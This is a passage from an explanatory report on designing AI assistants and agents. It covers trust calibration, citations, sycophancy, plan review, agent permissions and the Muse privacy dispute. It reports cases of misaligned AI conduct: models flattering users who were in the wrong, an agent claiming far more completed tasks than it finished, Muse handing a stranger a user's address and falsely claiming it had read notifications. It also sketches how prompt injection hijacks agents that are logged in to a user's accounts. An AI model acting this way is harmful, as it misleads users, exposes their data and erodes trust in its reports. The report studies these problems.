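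An older approach uses cognitive forcing functions, which make users think before they see the answer, for example by asking for their own answer first or by delaying the computer's. These designs are meant to counter anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, place them among earlier attempts to calibrate trust, which had some success but no guaranteed effect. Most research on reliance from that period used systems that gave a single classification, not a page of fluent text. Unlike cognitive forcing designs, a chat assistant normally gives the full answer before the user has thought about the question for long.

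### Whether the sources support the answer

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate, but ordinary products are less dependable. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results. They used a separate model to compare the cited statements with their sources. After correcting for that model's errors, they estimate that the sources supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

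Health questions may be a hard case. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study of simpler, non-medical questions in which only 11% of claims lacked support. The questions in their own sample were long and complicated compared with a Google search, although restricting the sample to short questions did not change the main conclusions.

Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of statements supported by citations and the score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them. The model may write much of the answer from what it learned in training and then attach pages that seem to match, but the study could not test this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found no reliable link between how often its six chatbots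 cited sources and how accurate they were. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second in how often it cited sources and fifth in accuracy.

The number of links in an answer doesn't reliably show whether the answer is right. A link is useful only if the user opens it and compares the page with the claim, and even that check cannot show what the answer leaves out. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the health overviews lost. A traveller could confirm every cited sentence about a hotel and still not learn that the street outside is being dug up.

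### How often people open them

People rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to share it. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The researchers controlled for features of the search but did not assign the overviews at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger an overview.

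Chatbot users seem to check sources more often. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of the systems tested. Satisfaction stayed high regardless. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users in the UK say they click through to links. The survey figure counts people and the others count visits or references, so they are not directly comparable.

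Observation also changes behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, participants talked through their reasoning in front of a researcher and clicked sources at a rate of 63.8%. In the online experiment, the rate was 25.8%, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source. A company that tests its citations by watching a few people use them will probably overestimate how often users check them.

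When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Even 37.0% is low for people who had accurate sources open. Those who opened sources also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to open sources, and more careful people may have done so more often, which could explain the difference in accuracy.

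Not clicking a citation can be reasonable if the answer hardly matters or the user already knows it. It becomes a problem when users treat the presence of a link as a substitute for checking. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made them trust answers more without making them feel a need to check. Those who did check often went to the same sources the assistant had used, which is a weak test if a source is wrong.

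*Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between competing answers, found that people preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations increased preference almost as much (coefficient 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). A company that trained its assistant only on such choices would have almost no reason to make the citations relevant.

### Saying how sure the answer is

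A statement of uncertainty could direct people to the claims most likely to be wrong, so that they don't have to check everything. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot had either no indicator, source icons, a high- or low-confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, or sources together with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers.

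A high-confidence label raised the average rating of an answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, the same increase as when the answer was right. The researchers found no sign that people discounted high confidence when the answer was wrong, so an undeserved label could cancel out the effect of anything they had noticed themselves. A confidence label can improve both rates of appropriate reliance only if it is usually low on wrong answers and high on right ones, but the agents in the previous section were badly overconfident about their own work.

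The effects were small, and participants rated a screenshot instead of acting on an answer. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, but wrong answers presented with high confidence lost the most trust.

Another problem is that people disagree about what "confidence" means, as interviews with eight chatbot users showed. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, yet in the large experiment trust was lowest for percentages.

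Villavicencio and colleagues asked whether more detail about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the last saw red shading on the most uncertain words.

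People who saw shaded words accepted 88.6% of the right answers, compared with 82.7% in the group without uncertainty information. They also rejected fewer of the wrong ones (42.7% compared with 48.3%), so accuracy was about 65% in both groups. As in the invented hotel example, the interface increased acceptance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had asked for a similar design, with doubtful passages in bold or highlighted.

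The diagram of reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it did reduce outside checking. People opened a link on an estimated 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere. The three displays differed in visual style and in how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in detail, so the study cannot isolate the effect of detail.

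The wording of a doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. The traveller would probably find it more useful to know the reason for the doubt, for instance that the assistant found the room's price but not its cancellation deadline. They then have one fact to look up and don't have to work out what 70% confidence means.

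### Long research reports

Some assistants offer a research mode that searches the web for several minutes and returns a long report with citations throughout. Someone moving to a new city might use it to compare neighbourhoods by rent, transport and noise. Unlike a short answer, the report lets the reader see how the many pieces of evidence fit together, but it also gives them far more to check.

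*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words and found a median of roughly 75 in-text citations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, opening a source was associated with about one extra minute per question. At that rate, checking 75 citations would take about an hour and a quarter, and academic papers take longer to search than web pages.

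*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models, using another model to judge each citation. In reports from the 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would usually be reassured, even in many cases where the page doesn't support the claim.

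More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for two of the models, support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% to 17%, and support for Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed just as relevant. The researchers suspect that a model with too much material mixes up which fact came from which page. A user would expect a longer search to produce a more reliable report.

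These figures may be too pessimistic. The method treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and it counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that measured support at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The paper also distinguishes sources that do not exist from real sources that do not support the claim. Software can find most dead links, but finding an unsupported claim requires reading the page.

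Even at Onweller and colleagues' best rate of 77%, a report with 75 citations would contain about 17 that fail. A reader who checked ten at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one failure. The reader would then know to treat the report with care, but not which other citations fail. It makes more sense to check the few claims that could change the decision. For the neighbourhoods, these might be the rent and the journey to work.

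### Advice depends on the person asking

A factual question often contains everything needed to answer it, but good advice also depends on the person asking. A hotel on a steep street could suit most travellers but be useless to a wheelchair user who didn't think to mention the wheelchair. The assistant can ask about access first, or it can recommend the hotel and name a second one for anyone who needs a lift. Either way, the traveller learns that the recommendation depends on access.

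The health overviews often failed to take the person's situation into account. Some of Agnoli and colleagues' questions left out details that a good answer would ask for. On the questions with criteria for awareness of context, the overviews earned only 32.3% of the available points. A citation would not have helped with the incomplete questions, since no web page contains the missing details about the user.

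When a user asks about a quarrel, the assistant hears only one side, often without facts that the other person knows, and the user would probably like to be told they were right. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they did more than is warranted. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

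That example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), who tested 11 models. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only cases where the forum had decided that they had. The models approved of the person's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

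The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the approving model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

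Participants rated the quality of the agreeable advice 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Replacing a warm tone with a neutral one did not reduce the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI system. Making an assistant sound less friendly would therefore probably not solve the problem.

The evidence that agreeable advice is worse is strongest for the imagined disputes, because other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may well have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap between the groups could come from approval making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more apologetic, or both. Still, approval made a model more popular even when there was good reason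 to think the user had behaved badly.

This makes advice harder to evaluate than factual answers. The two rates can only be measured when there is an agreed right answer, and much advice has none, so a company may fall back on users' ratings, which reward agreement. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so checking whether replies do this may be a better test. An assistant could routinely present that view as an alternative reading of the events, although the experiments did not test whether this would help.

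### Why have a conversation at all?

Leaving users to decide which answers to accept can make the result worse on hard factual questions, because people are not very good at it. If Theta were right 90% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, someone who used their own judgement, with both explanations and sources, would get about 74%.

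The argument for conversation is much stronger when users are still working out what they want. Participants in Apple's study preferred suggestions and discussion at that stage. Even a wrong suggestion can help, because the traveller who sees a cheap room an hour from the centre may realize that they care more about location than price, and say so in the next message. Participants in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study often used answers this way, as a starting point for deciding what to do next.

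Leaving the decision to the user also protects them when some mistakes are worse than others. The 74% figure gives every error the same weight, but a traveller who wrongly rejects a good hotel spends a few more minutes searching, while one who wrongly accepts a non-refundable room may lose its full price. It can therefore be worth rejecting several good recommendations to avoid one bad booking.

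## Turning a request into an agreed plan

After a conversation about hotels, the traveller might write, "The Harbour looks good. Can you get it for those nights?" This could be a question about whether the hotel has a room or an instruction to book one. In an app that can both talk and act, the first reading calls only for a reply, while the second results in a payment.

### From talking to acting

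If the agent mistakes a question for an order, the traveller gets a booking they did not ask for. The opposite mistake is less obvious but can be just as bad. If the agent mistakes an order for a question, it replies that the Harbour has a room, and the traveller thinks they have booked it and arrives to find no reservation.

For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected a week of requests from four blind or low-vision people who had never used an agent before. Of the 616 meaningful messages, 12 asked about the software rather than requesting an action, such as whether the person could insert a video into a slide. Their agent, also called Morae, sorts messages into questions and commands, and it sorted 96% of a test sample correctly. The sample contained the 12 questions from the field study and an equal number of commands, so 96% probably means one mistake in 24. The message about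 the Harbour is also harder to sort than most because it is worded as a question but may be a command.

An interface can avoid guessing by requiring the user to do something distinctive to start the work, such as typing "@Computer use" in Gemini's Mac app. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that proposes a plan and starts on it only when the user presses "Accept" or types the word. If the agent can answer a follow-up message without acting, it does so immediately. Otherwise, it draws up a new plan. For example, it would answer "What time is check-in?" straight away but respond to "make it four nights" with a plan for the traveller to accept.

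Users also need to see that the agent is still acting. People in Cheng and colleagues' study at Apple suggested giving the agent a mouse pointer of a different colour, or dimming the screen while it is in control. None of these studies compared one signal with another. The argument for an explicit start is that an extra click is much less trouble than an unwanted booking.

### What a request leaves out

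The agent in the field study was an open-source program that did not stop to ask about preferences. It reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 113 cases it made an error carrying out the task. In the other 182, the request left something open and the agent settled it without asking.

Of these 182 requests, 107 lacked a detail or a clear criterion. People asked for a flight without giving a date, or for the "best chocolate" without saying what they meant by best. The other 75 matched several things on the screen. One person asked for the cheapest sparkling water when several flavours shared the lowest price.

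| What is unclear | Hotel example | When the agent can notice | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing detail | The traveller gives no dates | On reading the message | Ask at once, unless the old booking gives the dates |
| Several matching items | Two rooms cost $140, and one includes breakfast | On reaching the results page | Pause there and explain the difference |
| An unstated preference | The traveller sleeps badly near traffic | Perhaps never | Make an assumption and state it |

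Horvitz's rule, described earlier, helps decide whether a question is worth asking, but the agent must also decide when to ask it. If it asks immediately, the traveller can answer before turning to something else. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study also preferred to get several questions in one interruption. But the agent can't detect that two rooms cost the same until it has seen the results. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted questions before the agent started, while others wanted it to stop at the page where the choice appeared.

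Users rarely notice such assumptions. Interviews after the field study showed that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants had not realized that several options fitted their request. Screen readers make such options harder to notice because they present a page piece by piece. A sighted traveller working in another window would also miss the second room.

Some participants in the Apple study would let an agent use their calendar or past choices to fill gaps in a request, but they also wanted control over this. For example, the agent could show them what it knew and ask before using that information.

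### Pausing at the choice

Morae's purpose is to find the right moment to stop. At each step, it gives a large AI model the user's request, the current page and a record of its actions so far. The model then works through three stages:

1. It identifies any actions it should take first, because they follow from a stated preference or reveal information needed for a choice. Sorting rooms by price is one example.
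2. It writes itself questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several rooms fit the request. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".
3. It checks whether it has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice.

Peng and colleagues write the result as two indicators. *A* is 1 if any answer in the second stage is "yes", and *I* is 1 if the agent has enough detail. After taking the necessary first actions, Morae continues if *A* = 0, gathers more information if *A* = 1 and *I* = 0, and pauses if both are 1. With the two $140 rooms, it would sort the results, find the tie and look up what each price includes before pausing. It would then build a small form whose labelled buttons for the options can be read aloud by a screen reader.

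The researchers tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. They ran each task three times. An agent succeeded if it stopped at exactly the right step or, where no pause was needed, finished without stopping.

| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
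| Checking questions written once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| New checking questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Morae's small overall lead depends on the test's even split between tasks that need a pause and tasks that don't. On these figures, it beats Operator only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 38% of the tasks that the agent reported finishing needed one, so Operator would have scored slightly higher. However, the test counts every failure equally. An unnecessary pause delays the traveller by a few seconds, while a missed one could get them the wrong room, so Morae's errors may still be preferable. About four in ten of its pauses came at the wrong step or in tasks that needed none.

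Ten other blind or low-vision people then did shopping, calendar and document tasks with Morae, Operator and the agent from the field study. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae (4.0 compared with 3.0). They also took longer with Morae (129 seconds compared with 87). All ten preferred Morae, though one was comfortable letting it continue alone and suggested letting users set how often it stops.

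The agents differed in how they reported their progress as well as in whether they paused. Operator showed a stream of screenshots, which a screen reader cannot read, while Morae used sounds and spoken confirmations. Some of the improvement probably came from participants being able to tell what the agent was doing.

### What companies tell their models

Developers also try to build this judgement into the model. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files. OpenAI expects the model to ask questions where appropriate, limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. A booking agent could therefore copy the number of guests from the old reservation without asking, but it should not cancel the traveller's dinner just because the new hotel is across town.

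Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks the moment before a destructive action is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

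These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models do not always comply. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" that OpenAI's systems are still moving towards. The advice on questions is also only a default that developers and users can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists it among the "guideline" level rules.

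Prompting alone may do little to make a model pause when it should. In the first row of the Morae table, GPT-4o had three examples and an instruction to pause whenever the user's preferences were unclear, but it stopped at the right step only 18% of the time. Newer models trained on such guidelines may do much better, but a developer would have to test that.

### Reading and editing a plan

One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study called plan review "pre execution debugging". Participants wanted plans to mark risky steps, such as logging in, creating an account or paying. Some thought an agent should always show a plan, while others wanted one only for tasks that were long, risky or unfamiliar, or that involved several sites.

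Magentic-UI shows a plan for every task. A coordinating program called the Orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists the steps in ordinary language and assigns each to an agent that specializes in browsing the web, writing code or handling files. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand. The user can rewrite a step, send a message about it or ask for a new plan, repeating this until they accept. They can also save a plan that worked and run it again.

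Editing the plan lets people add knowledge that the agent lacks, even when their request is clear. If a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, the agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step.

Twelve people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add a personal preference. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, and three said the agent had not incorporated their changes. One admitted to being lenient with the plans because the system was new to them.

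Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% in a separate test with a simulated user who had a human-written solution to each problem. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help later and supply an answer if the agent gave none, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that divides the work between user and agent more explicitly. The tool runs inside a document editor for scientific researchers. The researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent suggests several plans. The researcher picks one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. They can also correct a step's output, such as a list of papers, and continue from the corrected version. The agent waits when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

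In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (median rating 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. They edited about a third of the 86 plan steps and reassigned 17%. Because the chat window had no editable plan, the study cannot separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of correcting results along the way.

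Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and writing. A traveller could divide the steps in the same way, letting the agent search for hotels but choosing between the last few themselves.

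### Whether reviewing a plan produces well-placed trust

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran a much larger test with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. It then carried out the plans in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed.

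Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 and counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

| What participants could change | Well-placed trust in the plan | Average plan score | Tasks with a correct result |
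|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| Actions only | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan only | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

Involving people in planning did not help them judge which plans to trust. The figures were near 50% because people trusted nearly every plan and half of the plans were good, not because they were guessing. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the good ones and distrusted only 13% of the flawed ones, which are the two rates of appropriate reliance from the previous section.

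Editing also made the plans slightly worse on average. It helped with the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also damaged plans that were already right. On the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% when people could edit it. Those who worked on the plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

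The currency task is a somewhat unfair test of judgement. Its plan mentioned both transactions, so it looked complete to anyone who had forgotten the tutorial's rule of one action per step. Participants also had only a small bonus at stake. One wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Today's models write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so misplaced trust should be less common, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

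A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result either. Of 717 attempts that began with a plan scoring 5, 235 failed, mostly because the agent entered a wrong value or could not produce a valid action. In the Japan task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, even though the plan was right.

Plan review may have two uses, which would help explain the studies' different results. Users of Magentic-UI mostly added information that only they had, such as their preferences, and many found this easy. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to find the agent's mistakes, and they did this badly. A plan should therefore show the facts that the user is best placed to correct.

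### Two plans for the same hotel

Suppose the traveller writes, "My hotel has cancelled. Book me another room for the same dates, near the old one and at about the same price." An agent could offer this plan:

1. Search for available hotels near the original location.
2. Compare the options and select the best one.
3. Complete the reservation.

Nothing in it is wrong, and it would suit almost any hotel booking, so the traveller has very little to disagree with. A better plan commits the agent to details:

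1. Search for a room for one adult within 1 km of the cancelled hotel, arriving Friday 5 March and leaving Monday 8 March (three nights).
2. Keep rooms that cost up to $150 a night, including taxes, with free cancellation. (The request did not mention cancellation, so this is an assumption.)
3. Show the three nearest rooms. **You choose.**
4. Fill in the form with the name and email address from the old booking.
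5. **Stop for your approval** before paying.

| Error | Can the traveller catch it in the first plan? | Can they catch it in the second? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the wrong nights, because the traveller leaves on Sunday | No | Yes, in step 1 |
| The agent has misread the old price | No | Yes, in step 2 |
| The agent has guessed wrongly about cancellation | No | Yes, in step 2 |
| The agent intends to pay without asking | Only if they take "complete" to include paying | Yes, if step 5 is missing |
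| The agent types 6 March into the form by mistake | No | No |

The second plan takes longer to read, and one of He's participants complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". But the extra words are dates, prices and decisions that the traveller might want to change. The plan leaves out steps the traveller would have no reason to edit, such as opening the site and pressing "Search". It gives the traveller a chance to notice the extra night, though they may still accept the plan without noticing. No experiment described here compared vague plans with specific ones. The last error in the table can only appear once the agent starts work, so the traveller still needs to check the dates before paying.

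### When the plan changes

An agreed plan can stop working partway through, for example if the agent finds no room under $150 within 1 km. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator checks in each round whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator writes a new one and needs the user's approval to continue. Three of the 12 study participants wanted changes to the plan to be more visible, and three found it excessive to have to approve changes they had requested themselves. A designer could avoid the second problem by asking for approval only when the agent proposes the change.

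If a researcher's edit makes the later steps of a plan incoherent, Cocoa automatically replaces them. This happened 14 times in the lab study, and some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the results of those steps were still useful.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted the agent to point out and explain any departure from the agreed plan, either when it happened or in a summary at the end. The better time probably depends on what has changed. If the agent switches booking sites because the first one is down, a line in the summary is enough. Before raising the price limit to $170, it should stop and show the new figure beside the old one, because the traveller agreed to the original limit.

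Users also change their minds. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people's idea of a correct result often shifted while the agent was working. The traveller might see the hotels on a map and decide that being near the station matters more than being near the old hotel. The plan therefore needs to stay editable after the agent has started. People in He's experiment could not edit the plan at that point, so those who noticed the missing currency transaction during the work had no way to add a step for it.

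## Setting what the agent can see and change

An agent can depart from an agreed plan while the user is away. Its permissions still limit what it can see and change, because the operating system or the product enforces them. For example, an agent without access to the user's messages cannot read them by mistake, even if it badly misunderstands the request.

To replace the cancelled room, the agent needs a browser, a booking site, the old confirmation and eventually a way to pay, but not the traveller's text messages, tax returns or work email. However, it is often easier to grant access to everything than to work out exactly what a task needs.

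### Why access matters more for an agent

Prompt injection can do more harm when an agent reads a web page while logged in to the user's accounts. If the agent obeys text injected into the page, it could open a private file or send an email that appears to come from the user.

Narrowing an agent's scope reduces what it can do if it obeys such text, though it doesn't make the agent less likely to obey. Suppose an agent can read the web, email, documents and text messages, and can send information through all of these except documents. That gives 12 combinations of a place to read and a place to send. Removing access to text messages leaves six. The combinations are not equally dangerous, but each new app adds to the risk from the apps the agent already has.

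Narrow access also limits the damage from ordinary errors, but it cannot stop an agent from misusing something the task requires. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* retells how a man asked Meta's agent Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price, gave the buyer the man's home address, and failed to tell the man when the buyer came to collect the keyboard. A list of allowed apps would not have helped, because Muse was working in the right app. Preventing this kind of mistake requires approval of the individual action.

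### The layers of permission scope

Users and developers can limit an agent in several ways, and can combine them.

| Layer | What it prevents | What it costs | What users can misunderstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | Reading protected data or controlling other apps without consent | Time spent on settings and requests | Blocking an app from reading a folder may not stop it from saving files there |
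| Allowed apps and sites | Work in any app or on any site outside the list | The agent may miss a cheaper room on another site | A browser counts as one app but may be logged in to many accounts |
| Chosen folders | Searches through the user's other files | The agent cannot find a document stored elsewhere | The settings may not show all the access an app has |
| Separate accounts | Use of the main account's email, saved logins and cards | Setting up the account, and losing saved details or loyalty points | A second browser profile separates logins but not files on the computer |
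| Isolated workspace | Contact with files and apps on the user's own computer | Copying files in and results out | A purchase made there is still a real purchase |

An allowed site can also contain text from strangers, such as the hotel descriptions and reviews on a booking site that a traveller trusts. A list of allowed sites therefore makes prompt injection less likely but does not rule it out.

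An isolated workspace is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs. Deutscher reports that Muse can use one in the cloud. If the traveller copies only the hotel confirmation into such a machine, the agent cannot open their tax returns. But if they also log in to their main email account there, the agent can read all their email despite the isolation.

Gemini's background window on the Mac keeps the agent out of the user's way but doesn't provide that kind of isolation, because Gemini still operates the user's own apps there.

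### What a Mac lets an app read

It can be hard to know what an app on a Mac can reach. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains how macOS 26.4, the version current in spring 2026, controls access to protected folders. When an app tries to list the contents of a protected folder or open a file in it, macOS checks a database of the user's decisions and the app's digital signature to determine whether the app has approval, then allows or refuses the request.

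A user can also give access by choosing a file. If the traveller selects the hotel confirmation in the usual Open window, macOS treats the choice as permission and shows no further request. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) calls this intent, as distinct from consent. An app that searches every document needs consent, because the user cannot pick each file by hand. For a single booking, choosing the file is easier and safer.

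The Mac's Privacy & Security settings do not show access that an app gains through the user's intent, so someone who checks them to see what an agent can read may get an incomplete answer. This access can last until the user resets the permissions and restarts the Mac. Tsai, in *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, had assumed that it ended when the app closed.

Folder protection in macOS 26.4 also restricted only reading. An app that could not open files in the Documents folder could still save new ones there if the ordinary file permissions allowed it. A user who thinks a blocked folder is locked would not expect new files to appear in it.

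Permission can also pass from one program to another. Terminal is the Mac app for typing commands, and macOS treats most tools that run inside it as part of Terminal. If the user gives Terminal access to the whole disk, those tools get it too. An agent started from Terminal would normally get the same access, even if the user granted it months earlier for something else.

The broadest permission for reading data on a Mac is Full Disk Access, which opens nearly all of the user's files, including email, messages and browsing history. Granting it is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble reaching a folder, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). This can leave many apps with access they do not need. But Full Disk Access cannot override the ordinary file permissions that separate users of the same Mac, as The Eclectic Light Company has also explained.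 A separate user account for the agent is therefore a stronger barrier than a separate browser profile.

A limit is much less useful if the agent can remove it. According to a developer quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, macOS 27, released in 2026, moved the database of privacy decisions to a place where even software with Full Disk Access cannot change it. macOS 27 also blocks other programs from the data folders of some apps, including Firefox.

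### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his private messages without permission. Aten had declined to connect the Mac's Messages app but later found the connection enabled in Muse's settings.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone said Muse needed both Full Disk Access from macOS and a Messages connector, a switch in Muse itself. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, compares the two accounts and finds Aten's confusing. Aten seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, but did not say so directly.

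The developer Manton Reece tested whether an app could get around the Mac's protection of the Messages database. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) reports that code added to another Mac app could not read the database without Full Disk Access. An attempt to go through Terminal brought up a request that Aten would have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

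These tests make it likely that macOS enforced its own rule, but they do not show why the Messages connector was on. Aten could have granted Full Disk Access for another purpose and still refused to share his messages. Meta would then be right about the Mac permission, but Aten would still have a reasonable complaint about Muse.

Muse made the dispute harder to settle by telling Aten that it had read his notifications, a claim Reece considers a clear fabrication. Asking an agent what it can access is therefore a poor substitute for checking its permissions.

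### Apple's response

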